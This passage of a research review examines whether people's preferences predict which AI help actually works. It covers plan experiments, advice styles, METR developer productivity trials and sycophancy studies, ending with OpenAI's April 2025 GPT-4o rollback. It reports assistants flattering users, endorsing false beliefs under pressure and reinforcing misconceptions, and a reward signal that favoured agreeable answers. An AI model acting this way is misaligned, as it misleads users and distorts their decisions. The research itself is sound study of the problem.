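The selection of studies may also affect the measured agreement, but the direction is unclear. Nielsen and Levy relied on published comparisons. Researchers may prefer to publish a new design that does well on every measure, which would raise agreement, or a surprising conflict, which would lower it. Hornbæk and Law obtained data from only 19% of the studies they wanted, and researchers who share data may differ from those who don't. Sauro and Lewis used mostly unpublished tests, which limits publication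 bias, but they depended on 12 donors and had conducted 13 of the 90 tests themselves.

Sauro and Lewis's main explanation is the timing of the question. A rating given straight after a task is likely to reflect that task, while a rating at the end of the test may also reflect the brand, earlier use or an especially bad first task. Their end-of-test correlations are close to those Hornbæk and Law found for similar measures, which were .145 between satisfaction and time and .196 between satisfaction and errors. Raghavan and Perlman also found a fairly strong correlation of .49 between confidence during the task and speed.

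But the comparison across all the tests overstates the effect of timing, because different tests supplied the two sets of ratings. Among 325 people who gave both kinds, Sauro and Lewis found that ratings after each task still correlated more strongly with performance than ratings at the end, but by a much smaller margin. The correlations were .43 and .35 for completion, .34 and .23 for errors, and .24 and .23 for time.

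### What a designer can infer from a preference

If a designer knows only that one user prefers design A after trying both, Hornbæk and Law's correlations suggest a chance of about 55% to 60% that the user also performs better with A. A group's average preference is better evidence. Nielsen and Levy's count suggests a chance of about 75%, although their correlation implies about 65%. Even at 75%, a designer who always followed users' preferences would choose the worse-performing design in one in four comparisons.

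A strong preference predicts which option someone will do better with more reliably than a slight one, but it can still be wrong. Under the same normal model with a correlation of .196, someone who prefers A by two standard deviations has about a 66% chance of doing better with it. At a correlation of .44, the chance is about 84%.

These estimates apply to people who have used the designs, as the studies' participants had. Nielsen (2001) advises against showing people alternatives and asking which they prefer, because people who have not tried a design judge it by surface features. The pooled studies cannot show how much less reliable those preferences are.

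A designer who knows more about the case can also predict agreement more accurately than by relying on the average rate. Users' preference deserves more weight if they can easily notice when they fail and the favoured design is unlikely to mislead most of them. If users can't see their errors, a short performance test is more informative than additional opinions. When no test is possible, following the preference is still better than choosing at random, and on average it would have given the users in Hornbæk and Law's studies a faster interface with fewer errors.

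## Experiments on whether people choose the AI help that works

Researchers have since made similar comparisons with help from AI. In some experiments, they ask people which of several kinds of help they prefer and test which works best. In others, they ask people how much AI helped them and compare the estimates with measured results. Only the first kind of experiment can show whether people choose the better help, because people can misjudge a benefit and still choose well. For example, a programmer may overestimate the time an assistant saves but still be right to use it because it makes the work less tiring.

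### Preferred plans and helpful plans

The basketball plans come from Planorama, an interface that Balepur and colleagues built to find out whether people prefer the plans that help them. The researchers chose 300 questions that GPT-4o had answered wrongly without a plan. Half were maths word problems and half were trivia questions that require several facts. Four language models wrote the plans, two for each question and 600 in all. The researchers instructed the models to vary the strategy, the number of steps and the level of detail, and not to reveal the answer.

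The 126 users came from university courses and online forums. About two thirds of them saw both plans for a question and picked the one they expected would help them answer more accurately and quickly, or marked a tie. The interface then gave them one of the two at random. It showed the plan one step at a time, next to a calculator for maths or a web search for trivia, and allowed 180 seconds. Users earned course credit or a dollar per question, and the 12 most accurate and fastest received another $50, so they had a reason to want the plan that worked. The researchers collected 5,584 comparisons and 4,388 attempts to carry out a plan.

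Nobody could try both plans for the same question, because they would know the answer after the first. Each plan therefore had its own small set of users, and one set could happen to be better at maths than the other. To correct for this, the researchers used item response theory, a method from educational testing that uses one set of exam answers to estimate both how difficult the questions are and how skilled the test-takers are.

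In Planorama, an item is a question together with one of its plans. If a user has skill θ and the item has difficulty β, then

P(correct at first attempt) = 1/(1 + exp(-γ(θ - β)))

where γ measures how sharply the item separates skilled users from unskilled ones. The curve has the same shape as the one in the Bradley-Terry model, with skill and difficulty in place of the scores of two answers.

For example, suppose γ is 1 for both plans for a question. Plan A went to users with a skill of 1, and 73% of them succeeded. Plan B went to users with a skill of -1, and 50% succeeded. Plan A has the better record, but the formula gives plan A a difficulty of 0 and plan B a difficulty of -1. A user with a skill of 0 would succeed 50% of the time with plan A and 73% of the time with plan B, so plan B is more helpful. The model can estimate that plan A's users were more skilled because it also uses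 their results on other questions.

The model treats time similarly. For successful attempts, the logarithm of the time follows a normal distribution whose mean rises with the item's difficulty and falls with the user's skill. The researchers left out the times of failed attempts, since a long failure could mean either confusion or persistence. A single underlying difficulty affects both accuracy and time, and the plan with the lower difficulty counts as more helpful. Both plans are for the same question, so the question's own difficulty doesn't affect the comparison.

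### How well preferences predicted helpfulness

The plan that most users preferred was the more helpful one in 52.0% of the maths pairs and 55.7% of the trivia pairs, compared with 50% for guessing. The researchers also tried several other ways of predicting which plan would help users more, including six reward models that had done well on a standard test. A tie counts as half a correct prediction.

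| Way of choosing between two plans | Maths | Trivia |
|---|---|---|
| The plan most users preferred | 52.0% | 55.7% |
| The plan GPT-4o judged more helpful to users | 58.7% | 56.3% |
| The plan a GPT-4o agent did better with | 57.3% | 62.7% |
| The plan a reward model scored higher (range for six models) | 51.3% to 60.0% | 50.7% to 53.3% |

None of these reached 63% accuracy. The most accurate result was for trivia plans, and it came from giving the plans to an agent, a program that used GPT-4o to carry out the steps with the same kinds of tools, and seeing which plan it did better with.

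With 150 pairs in each subject, the percentages have a standard error of about four points, so the users' results are not clearly better than guessing. They are also consistent with the 55% to 60% implied by correlations in older usability research.

Because each plan was attempted only a few times, the researchers must also sometimes have mislabelled the more helpful plan. If the labels were right three quarters of the time and the errors were random, a true agreement of 61% would show up as about 56%. The real agreement may therefore be somewhat higher than reported, but it is unlikely to be very high, because under the same assumptions a true agreement of 80% would show up as 65%. The researchers also ranked the plans by accuracy alone, by time alone and by simple averages, and preferences still did not accurately predict which plan helped.

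Balepur and colleagues conclude that reward models are better at predicting what people like than what helps them. In trivia, all six models matched users' preferences more often (60% to 66% of pairs) than helpfulness (51% to 53%). The maths results are less clear, with two models matching preferences better, two matching helpfulness better and two matching both equally well.

### Whether people know what suits them personally

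A majority preference can hide differences between people. Perhaps one user thinks best in totals and another in averages, and each correctly picks the plan that suits them. The more popular plan could then lead to worse average performance even though nobody chose badly, and a developer could remove the mismatch between preference and performance by learning each user's preferences separately.

The interface ignored users' choices when it assigned plans, so the researchers could compare how people did with the plan they had picked and with the other one. If people knew what suited them, they should have been faster or more accurate with their own choice. The researchers rarely detected a difference in speed or accuracy, so personalising the assistant to these preferences would have done little to help.

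### Why people picked the wrong plan

In 129 of the 300 pairs, most users preferred the less helpful plan. In one of these, the question depended on which country invented the sport played by the Auckland Aces, a cricket team. The popular plan used a single search to find the country. When one user tried it, the search tool returned a page about the Super Smash, a cricket competition, which did not contain the answer. The other plan split this into two smaller searches, and everyone who used it answered correctly. The popular plan was shorter and logically sound, and users could not have known in advance how the search tool would respond.

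Wording misled people too. For a question about the notable works of the director Andrew Stanton, one plan told users to look for his "major films" and the other for his "biggest box office hit". Users preferred the second wording, but only 67% of those who received it answered correctly, compared with all of those who received the first. Five people searched for "biggest box office hit" and ended up on the page for *John Carter*.

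To look for more general patterns, the researchers measured five simple features of the plans: number of steps, words per step, overlap with the wording of the question, variety of vocabulary and readability. These features accounted for 12% of the variation in users' preferences in maths and 14% in trivia, but almost none of the variation in helpfulness. They predicted the preferences of GPT-4o and the reward models much better, accounting for 37% of the variation in maths and 58% in trivia.

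Users generally liked short plans. In trivia, plans with fewer steps and fewer words per step were also more helpful. The models favoured trivia plans with more steps, so users' preferences about the number of steps were a better guide than the models'. In maths, none of the five features reliably predicted which plan would help.

Some plans were wrong. For one maths problem, every user picked a neatly structured plan that led to an incorrect answer instead of a correct plan with an unnecessary final step about rounding. A program that checked answers would have caught the error. But when the researchers examined 100 failed attempts by users and the GPT-4o agent on some of the least helpful plans, most failures came from carrying out a correct step badly. For example, one step was to calculate the cost of a bracelet at $2 for each letter in the name Jessica. The user counted six letters instead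 of seven and got $12 instead of $14.

As with the basketball plans, checking correctness alone would not close the gap. The researchers suggest that plans should also be simple enough to limit such slips, clear enough that people don't misread them, and interesting enough that people don't skip steps. They think developers can best learn these qualities from records of people using the plans.

Planorama covers only short questions with definite answers, and it measures a plan's helpfulness by how quickly and correctly people answer. Someone might prefer a slower plan because it teaches them more, although users in this experiment were asked to pick the plan that would help them answer quickly and correctly.

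### The favourite adviser and the effective one

Planorama's users judged the plans before trying them, whereas *It Matters How You Say It* (Sabouri, Saghi and colleagues, 2026) collected preferences after people had used the help. Its 98 participants, recruited online, judged whether each of 40 factual claims was true. For each claim, they gave a first answer and could then ask for advice, which they did 77% of the time. They could revise their answer before submitting it, and they learned immediately whether it was right.

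The advice came from eight advisers, each represented by a picture of an animal and each responsible for five of the claims. The researchers wrote the advice by hand, using evidence from Wikipedia, and gave each adviser a different style. At the end, people ranked the advisers.

People's favourite adviser used a style called Alternative Framing, which surrounds the key fact with distracting background. For the claim that nitrogen was discovered in 1772, it told people that Daniel Rutherford called the gas "noxious air" that year and explained why. People preferred it to each of the other seven advisers by a statistically significant margin. Accuracy rose by 10.3 percentage points with its advice, but the gain was not statistically significant (p = 0.088).

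An adviser called Scaffold Explanation came third. It led people through the reasoning one step at a time. For the claim that the Great Wall of China is made of reinforced concrete, it explained that the wall had to withstand swords and spears, that this did not require concrete, and that builders of the time used stone or packed earth. Accuracy rose by 21.6 points with this adviser, a highly significant gain. People took about 12 seconds longer per claim than with the Oracle, an adviser that simply stated the key evidence.

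People said they liked advice that was short, direct and easy to use, much as Planorama's users liked short plans. They particularly disliked being asked questions, and this dislike was a reasonable guide to which advice wouldn't help them. The Interpretive Alternative adviser, which raised competing readings of the claim and left people to sort them out, was one of the two least popular and produced no significant gain in accuracy. Socratic Questioning, which asked about missing evidence, ranked in the middle but did not improve accuracy at all.

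The experiment is too small to establish which style works best. Each adviser always had the same five claims, so the claims may explain some of the difference between 10.3 and 21.6 points. Since 26 of the 40 claims were false, an adviser could raise accuracy by making people more doubtful. The rankings of the four advisers in the middle, including Scaffold Explanation, did not differ significantly. Sabouri and colleagues also contradict themselves on whether Scaffold Explanation or the Oracle produced the largest gain.

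Even with feedback after every claim, people had little chance of noticing which adviser helped them most, because a difference of 11 points amounts to about half a claim out of five. Nor could they judge by their confidence, which rose with all eight advisers, including those that did not improve accuracy.

Two older experiments gave similar results. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested designs that made people think before accepting an AI's suggestion, for example by having them decide on their own first. These designs reduced reliance on wrong suggestions, but people gave the lowest ratings to the ones that reduced it most. In *The RealHumanEval* (2024), Mozannar and colleagues had programmers work with language models of varying ability. Programmers were more productive with models that scored higher on standard coding tests, but the programmers' preferences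 did not correlate with their performance.

### Developers who felt faster

The best-known evidence on programming concerns how much developers think AI helps them, and comes from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) recruited 16 developers who had worked on their software projects for an average of five years. The developers listed 246 real tasks, such as fixing bugs, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. The researchers then randomly allowed or barred AI on each task. Most developers used the code editor Cursor with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

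Developers took 19% longer to complete tasks when they could use AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. They had forecast that AI would reduce the time by 24%, and after the study they still believed it had reduced it by 20%. Experts in economics had predicted a 39% reduction, and experts in machine learning a 38% reduction.

The developers could predict fairly well which tasks would be long, and their forecasts for individual tasks had a correlation of about 0.6 with the actual times. But they misjudged the effect of AI, which is harder to see because a developer does each task only once, with AI or without it, and never finds out how long it would have taken the other way. Screen recordings show that developers with AI spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking for information, and instead spent time writing prompts, waiting for output and reviewing it. They accepted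 fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions.

Developers in this trial were not asked which way of working they preferred, but they were free to ignore the AI and still used it on about 84% of the recorded tasks where it was allowed. Some said it made the work easier, which could be a good reason to accept a longer task. But the developers believed they were also saving time, so they did not know that the easier work was taking longer.

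The slowdown is specific to early 2025 and to experts working on large projects they knew well. METR (2026) began a second experiment in August 2025, with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. AI reduced task time by an estimated 18% for the 10 developers who had taken part before (confidence interval from a 38% reduction to a 9% increase) and by an estimated 4% for the 47 new ones (from a 15% reduction to a 9% increase). Both intervals include zero.

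METR considers these figures unreliable because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some declined to take part, and 30% to 50% of the participants withheld tasks they did not want to risk doing unaided. One said he avoided submitting tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 hours without it. METR also paid $50 an hour instead of the original $150, which probably discouraged people further. Since the missing developers and tasks were the ones with the highest expected benefit, METR thinks the true saving is probably larger than its estimates. If so, developers by then both preferred to use AI and worked faster with it.

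People's estimates of the size of the benefit are still doubtful. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026, and the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. Respondents reported a smaller gain in the value of their work, with median answers between 1.4 and 2 times as much. The gains in speed and value can differ because people use AI for things they would not otherwise have bothered with. A researcher might build an interactive display of data in a fraction of the usual time, although the project hardly needs it.

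METR's staff, who knew about the earlier trial, reported smaller gains in value than any other group in the survey. METR also looked closely at seven people who reported at least a tenfold gain on two or more value questions. It could see published work from two of them and was confident that both had overstated the gain. The survey did not measure outcomes, so it cannot show how far off the typical answer was.

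A fixed task avoids the problem of developers choosing which work to submit. *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (METR, November 2026), a pilot study, gave everyone eight hours to speed up the same model-training script. It randomly assigned participants to one of two Anthropic models, Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. People with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to match the eight-hour result of people with Opus 4.6, which makes them about 1.8 times as fast. The pilot had no group working without AI, so it measures the improvement between models, not the total benefit of either.

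### Students who practised with a chatbot

Help can also improve performance on the current task and harm it later. *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) tested this in maths classes at a large high school in Turkey. According to PsyPost, the trial took place in autumn 2023 and included nearly 1,000 students in about 50 classrooms. In four 90-minute sessions covering about 15% of the term's maths curriculum, one group practised with only their textbooks and notes. A second group also had GPT Base, which worked much like ordinary ChatGPT, and a third group had GPT Tutor, a version with safeguards to protect learning.

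When the researchers took the chatbots away, students who had practised with GPT Base scored 17% lower than students who had never had a chatbot. Bastani and colleagues attribute this to students using it as a "crutch" during practice. The safeguards in GPT Tutor largely prevented the harm.

This evidence is about students' performance, not which chatbot they preferred. It still gives developers a reason to test students without the chatbot before deciding that a preference is mistaken, because only such a test shows whether practising with the chatbot prepared them for an unaided exam.

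## Experiments on how people rate agreeable and candid assistants

The plans in Planorama and the advisers in Sabouri and colleagues' experiment differed in length, wording and method at once. Other researchers have varied one property, how readily an assistant agrees with its user. They typically give the same language model different system prompts (standing instructions that users don't see) and randomly assign people to the resulting versions. They then compare people's immediate ratings with what those people later believe, intend or produce.

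When asked in general terms, people say they want candour. Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, cite an international survey in which people mentioned truthfulness more often than any other value they wanted from AI. After a conversation with an assistant, people often rate the agreeable version higher, but the size of the difference depends on the task and on what that version is compared with.

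### Advice about personal conflicts

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In two of them, 1,605 people imagined being the person at fault in a dilemma from a Reddit forum where readers vote on whether the writer was in the wrong. Each person read a reply that either endorsed their actions or, like the forum's readers, disapproved of them. In the third experiment, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their past for eight turns with a model that was either agreeable or critical. The agreeable model endorsed users' actions about as often as leading commercial assistants do.

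People rated the agreeable replies 9% to 15% higher in quality across the three experiments. In the live chat the difference was 9%, or about half a point on a seven-point scale. People were also 13% more willing to return to the agreeable model with similar questions and trusted it 6% to 9% more. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) had reported two of the three experiments under the same title about half a year earlier, and in both, people rated the agreeable replies 9% higher in quality.

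The agreeable replies had larger effects on how people judged themselves. People who read them rated themselves more "in the right" than people who read the critical replies, by 62% and 43% in the imagined dilemmas and 25% in the live chat. They were also less willing to apologise, improve the situation or change their own behaviour, by 28% and 21% in the imagined dilemmas and 10% in the live chat. When people wrote a message to the other person in the conflict, 75% of those given critical advice apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those given agreeable advice.

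The agreeable replies were less likely to mention the other person's point of view, which may be one reason for these effects. People often described the agreeable models as "objective" or "fair", so they probably did not realise the advice was one-sided.

The evidence of harm is stronger for the imagined dilemmas than for the live chat. Answers to the dilemmas can be compared with the forum's verdict, although that verdict reflects the norms of one online community. Nobody checked who was at fault in the real conflicts discussed in the live chat, and some of the people who became surer of themselves may have been right.

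Cheng and colleagues compared the agreeable version only with a critical one, so the 25% difference could mean that agreement made people more self-righteous, that criticism made them doubt themselves, or both. They did not include a neutral version, partly because people often read neutral replies as approval.

Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying*, did use a neutral version that presented several perspectives without agreeing or disagreeing. In one experiment, 1,099 people considered conflict scenarios. Compared with a conversation with the neutral version, a single conversation with the agreeable one did not make people blame the other person in the conflict more or consider that person's perspective less. These measures differ from those of Cheng and colleagues, but the result suggests that criticism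 accounts for part of the difference they found.

### Political opinions

In *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, Rathje, Ye and colleagues (2025) tested agreement in political discussions with 3,285 people across three experiments. Hedrih (2026) describes the designs in *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are "better than average"*. In the first experiment, 1,083 people talked with versions of GPT-4o. One version validated their views on gun control, one questioned those views and one had no special instructions. A control group discussed owning cats and dogs. The second experiment used GPT-5 and covered abortion, immigration and universal healthcare.

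People preferred the agreeable chatbots to the ones that challenged them, and chose to use the agreeable ones more. Brief conversations with an agreeable chatbot made people's attitudes more extreme and more certain, while those with a challenging one had the opposite effect. The agreeable chatbots also raised people's opinion of themselves relative to the average person on traits such as intelligence and empathy.

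An opinion on gun control cannot be tested and found wrong, so greater certainty is not necessarily a worse outcome. People's judgements of bias are more worrying. They noticed the slant in the challenging chatbots, which they considered highly biased, but they considered the agreeable ones unbiased. The researchers had instructed both to respond in a particular direction.

### Four versions of one model

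Naveed and Fain measured accuracy as well as approval. They made four versions of GPT-5.4-mini, which they call personas. The objective persona put accuracy ahead of agreement and was instructed to keep its position unless the user gave a good reason to change it. The baseline had no added instructions. The soft-sycophantic persona affirmed users before gently raising any concerns, and the hard-sycophantic persona agreed even when it had doubts.

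To test accuracy under pressure, the researchers used TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed to elicit common falsehoods. After the model answered each question, a simulated user repeatedly argued for a different, incorrect answer. The objective persona ended with the right answer 81.9% of the time, the baseline 59.6% and the hard-sycophantic persona 8.7%. On a general knowledge test without this pressure, all four versions of the model scored between 53% and 54%, so the prompts had changed how easily the model gave way without changing its general knowledge.

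The baseline's result matters more for ordinary users than the 8.7%, which came from a persona told never to say that the user was wrong. The baseline had no instruction to flatter anyone, yet it was 22 percentage points less accurate than the objective persona.

Naveed and Fain measured approval by having 200 people discuss three policy questions with one of the personas. The questions were whether social media companies should moderate content more strongly, whether a four-day working week should be standard, and whether governments should ban single-use plastics. People rated the objective persona significantly lower for respect and satisfaction than each of the others. They also trusted it less than the baseline.

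The table shows how much higher people rated the other personas than the objective one, on five-point scales and after statistical adjustment. The last column comes from a separate writing experiment, in which a language model graded emails from 0 to 5.

| Persona | Accuracy under pressure | Respect | Satisfaction | Gain in writing score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objective | 81.9% | – | – | 0.34 |
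| Baseline | 59.6% | +0.78 | +0.64 | 0.29 |
| Soft-sycophantic | 44.7% | +0.71 | +0.47 | 0.32 |
| Hard-sycophantic | 8.7% | +0.81 | +0.52 | 0.24 |

Neither sycophantic persona received significantly higher ratings than the baseline. One reason may be that the baseline was already agreeable. In one test of agreement with users' stated views, where 50% would be neutral, it agreed 71.7% of the time, compared with 54.8% for the objective persona and 89.5% for the hard-sycophantic one. The baseline's average satisfaction rating was also already 4.41 out of 5, which left little room for improvement. Making this model more sycophantic would have greatly reduced its accuracy under pressure without detectably raising its ratings.

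The personas also did not differ significantly in how often people changed their opinions, which happened in about 37% of discussions, or in the average change in confidence. People lost confidence in 13.9% of discussions with the objective persona and 3.6% with the baseline, although the evidence for a difference across all four personas was borderline. These results are weaker than those of Rathje and colleagues, perhaps because this experiment was much smaller, the topics were less divisive and the objective persona was not instructed to challenge everyone.

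In the writing experiment, 198 people each wrote two emails, one to a shop that had sent the wrong headphones and one to a property manager about noisy neighbours. They got at least two rounds of feedback from one of four assistant personas and revised the drafts themselves. People with the objective persona added about 15 words on average, compared with about 7 for those with the soft-sycophantic persona. But the quality of the final emails did not differ significantly across personas (p = 0.959).

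This null result counts against the assumption that candid feedback always produces better work, but it does not show that the feedback was equally useful. The confidence interval for the difference between the objective persona and the baseline runs from -0.13 to 0.18 points, while the average improvement from first to final draft was only 0.30, so a difference of half that size is still possible. All four personas also had the same extra instructions to identify problems in the draft, which probably made their feedback more alike. A short complaint about headphones may also leave little for candid criticism to improve.

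The accuracy figures and the approval ratings came from different tasks, so Naveed and Fain did not show that people prefer an assistant after it has given them a wrong answer. The policy questions had no right answers, so the objective persona could annoy people by disagreeing but had little chance to help them by correcting a mistake.

### Uncorrected mistakes in a technical task

In *Invisible Saboteurs*, Bo, Kazemitabaar and colleagues (2025) used a task in which a chatbot's agreement could do measurable damage. They asked 24 undergraduates who knew the basics of machine learning to repair two programs that trained a model to classify data. Each program contained four planted errors. One error, for example, was that the training data had ten times as many examples of one category as of the other, and the program did nothing to compensate. Students wrote down what they thought was wrong,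 then worked with a chatbot for 10 to 15 minutes. Each student used an agreeable chatbot for one program and a more candid one for the other.

Both chatbots ran on GPT-4.1. Another language model with access to the solutions read the student's messages and reported any misconceptions to both chatbots. The researchers instructed the agreeable chatbot to support the student's beliefs anyway. They gave the other no instruction about agreement, and it usually corrected the mistakes.

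The researchers scored each repaired model on new data and calculated its improvement as a percentage of what fixing every error would have achieved. Students achieved 49% of that possible improvement with the candid chatbot and 5% with the agreeable one, and the 5% was not significantly different from zero. Results varied widely between students, but the difference between the chatbots was statistically significant (p = 0.003).

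Before and after each task, students rated 12 statements about the program from certainly false to certainly true. Their wrong beliefs moved significantly towards the truth with the candid chatbot, but not with the agreeable one. The number of correct beliefs did not differ significantly between the two chatbots, so the candid one mainly changed how confident students were.

Students asked the two chatbots about the same number of questions based on misconceptions and relied on each about equally often. They spent more of their time following useless advice when they used the agreeable one. One student asked about a problem that didn't exist, received code to solve it and spent several turns trying to make the code run. The student said afterwards, "When I don't know, I just follow the chatbot."

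Yet students did not rate the chatbots significantly differently for helpfulness, reliability or enjoyment. Seventeen of the 24 (71%) did not notice any difference related to sycophancy, and some blamed themselves. One thought the session with the agreeable chatbot had gone badly because their own questions were poorly informed.

But the ratings partly reflected performance. Students rated the candid chatbot higher for suggesting alternative ideas, felt more engaged when using it, and thought they had improved the program more. Asking about progress on the task would have shown a developer some of the difference that asking only whether the chatbot was helpful would have missed.

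With 24 students, the experiment could easily have missed a modest difference in approval in either direction. It also gave the candid chatbot reliable information about where the user was wrong, which ordinary assistants lack. A correct answer can also hurt a rating. One student rejected the candid chatbot's accurate diagnosis, ignored its fix and later rated the chatbot as unreliable because of that diagnosis.

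### Three weeks of use and a free choice

Most of these conversations lasted a few minutes. Ibrahim and colleagues ran five main experiments with 3,075 people in total, one of which studied longer use. In that experiment, they randomly assigned 1,364 people to an agreeable, neutral or challenging version of GPT-4o, or to no AI. Those with an AI had 12 conversations over three weeks about personal matters such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep. The researchers chose situations in which the user was considering or had done something possibly unwise, so that agreement could do harm.

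The agreeable version stayed appealing over time. People found conversations with it more helpful than conversations with the other versions, felt better afterwards and were more inclined to act on its advice. They also felt increasingly understood as the weeks went by, although the chatbot kept no memory of earlier conversations. By the end, they were nearly as inclined to seek personal advice from it as from close friends and family. The gap between the two was 0.37 points smaller, on a seven-point scale, than among people who used the neutral version.

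People who used the agreeable version were slightly less satisfied with their real social interactions than people who used the neutral version (5.51 versus 5.70 out of 7). The researchers had preregistered this measure as exploratory. A statistical analysis linked the lower satisfaction to how closely the chatbot matched other people in making users feel understood.

Several feared effects did not appear. Compared with the neutral version, the agreeable one had no significant effect on how much time people spent with others, how understood they felt by them, or their intellectual humility (willingness to accept that one might be wrong). Emotional wellbeing did not differ among the three AI versions either. The measurable harm after three weeks was therefore small, and the researchers did not establish whether it would grow or fade over months.

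In another of the experiments, 500 people had a short conversation with each of the three versions, unlabeled and in random order, and then picked the one they would most like to continue with. Most people (54.6%) chose the agreeable version, well above the third expected by chance. They were more likely than the others to say that it understood them best, but not significantly more likely to say that it gave the most useful advice. Those who chose the challenging version more often said that its advice was the most objective.

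These reasons complicate the idea that people are fooled, because many seem to have known that they were choosing a pleasant conversation over better advice. That is a legitimate thing to want, but it differs from what people say they want from AI. Ibrahim and colleagues asked 228 people about a situation on which they wanted advice. The participants valued emotional support much more from someone close to them than from an AI, but valued practical information about equally from both. A separate group of 391 people rated the agreeable version higher than the neutral one for emotional support but not for information.

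People also chose after only three turns with each version, before they could act on the advice. 45.4% of them chose one of the other two versions, so an assistant trained to suit the majority would disappoint a large minority.

### Whether candour has to cost approval

Naveed and Fain's prompts varied candor and warmth together, although an assistant can be both candid and warm. The prompt for the objective persona asked for respect but also told the assistant to push back directly, keep its answers brief and skip unnecessary praise, whereas both sycophantic prompts asked for warmth. The low ratings for respect may therefore reflect a curt manner, disagreement or both, as Naveed and Fain acknowledge.

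Sun and Wang (2025), in *Be Friendly, Not Friends*, had 224 people discuss self-driving cars with a chatbot that was either complimentary or neutral in tone, and that either adopted the user's opinion or kept to a balanced view. Agreeing with the user made the neutral chatbot seem more authentic and raised trust in it, but it made the complimentary chatbot seem less authentic and lowered trust, probably because praise and agreement together looked insincere.

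The third experiment by Rathje and colleagues also tested manner separately from substance. Some of its 1,183 participants talked to chatbots that supplied facts for or against their view, and others to chatbots that only validated or disagreed. People's attitudes became more extreme and certain mainly because of the one-sided facts, while they enjoyed the chatbots because of the validation. This suggests that an assistant could present the evidence on both sides and keep much of what people enjoy by acknowledging their concerns.

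Rehani, Oldemburgo de Mello and colleagues (2026), in *The Social Sycophancy Scale*, found similar distinctions among people who read someone else's conversation with a chatbot. Readers who thought the chatbot enthusiastic trusted it more and were more willing to use it, while those who thought it flattering and eager to please trusted it less. Uncritical agreement was almost unrelated to trust or willingness to use the chatbot. These are correlations, so they don't show that adding enthusiasm would raise trust. If agreement appeals mainly to the person who receives it, raters who judge other people's conversations, as these readers did, may reward it less. This bears on Lambert's question about whether the prompt writer and the rater should be different people.

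Other results suggest that changing the tone is not enough. In one of their experiments with imagined dilemmas, Cheng and colleagues wrote both the endorsing and the disapproving replies in a warm, human-like style and a neutral, machine-like one. The warm style did not significantly change how right people felt or how willing they were to make amends, and it did not significantly raise their ratings of quality. It did reduce the endorsing reply's advantage in moral trust, which is belief in the adviser's integrity. Ibrahim and colleagues gave all their versions the same instructions on tone, and most people still chose the agreeable one. However, they also removed validating language from the neutral version's replies in a second pass, which may have made it sound cooler.

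Candour seems to lower an assistant's ratings less when it concerns the task than when it concerns the user. Bo and colleagues' candid chatbot could praise an idea before correcting it, and students fixing a program did not rate it significantly lower. But when someone describes a quarrel and is told that they behaved badly, the criticism is the main message, and a warm tone does not change it.

System prompts may also make candour appear to lower ratings more than it has to. A prompt to resist pressure can make a model blunt in conversations where nobody is wrong, while training could in principle teach it when a correction is worth making. Training can also increase sycophancy without any instruction to flatter, as it did in the GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew. These experiments measure how people respond to behaviour that researchers chose in advance, so they cannot show what behaviour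 a model would develop if trained on those people's ratings.

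## What ratings and records from deployed assistants show

Records from deployed assistants show how people rate conversations they started for their own reasons. OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o shows what can happen when a developer trains on such ratings.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI finished releasing the update on Friday, 25 April. It made ChatGPT flatter users, endorse their doubts, fuel their anger and urge impulsive actions. Users complained immediately. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) reports that one user mockingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT replied that the idea "has potential".

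The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial when tested alone, including changes to memory and the use of fresher data. Another added a reward based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. In its post-mortem, OpenAI says this signal is often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But such feedback can also favour agreeable answers. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

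An example with invented numbers shows how an added reward can do this. Suppose a candid answer scores 0.8 on the primary signal and 0.5 on the thumbs signal, while a flattering one scores 0.6 and 0.9. If the thumbs signal makes up 20% of the total, the candid answer wins by 0.74 to 0.66. At 40%, the flattering answer wins by 0.72 to 0.68, although the candid one still scores higher on the primary signal. OpenAI did not give its real weights in the post-mortem.

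OpenAI's standard pre-release tests gave good results, and so did an A/B test, in which a company gives a new version to some users and compares their behaviour with that of other users. In A/B tests, OpenAI looks at thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, choices between two answers and patterns of use. Hill and Valentino-DeVries, who with colleagues at the *New York Times* interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees, report that this version stood out among several candidates because users preferred its answers and were more likely to come back daily.

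Some of OpenAI's expert testers felt that the model was slightly off. The company writes that testers did not explicitly flag sycophancy during hands-on testing, and that its release process had no test for it. Employees described a more specific warning to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, saying that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone found the model too eager to validate users and set up a chat channel to discuss its sycophancy. Both accounts agree that OpenAI gave the favourable user data more weight than these concerns.

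On Sunday night, OpenAI changed the system prompt to reduce the flattery. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, from late March, and the process took about a day. Chief executive Sam Altman had described the last couple of updates as too sycophantic, but OpenAI didn't go back further than the March version because it would have lost improvements in maths, science and coding.

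The company promised to test for sycophancy before each release and to give hands-on testers more say. It also said it would block a release over problems with personality, reliability or deception even when A/B tests looked good, and might let volunteers try some models early.

### What the account leaves unproved

OpenAI calls its explanation an early assessment and writes only that each change may have contributed. To isolate the effect of the thumbs reward, it would have to compare models that differed only in that reward, and it reports no such comparison. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report more definitely that OpenAI's teams traced the problem to giving too much weight to exchanges users had liked, but they give no measurements either.

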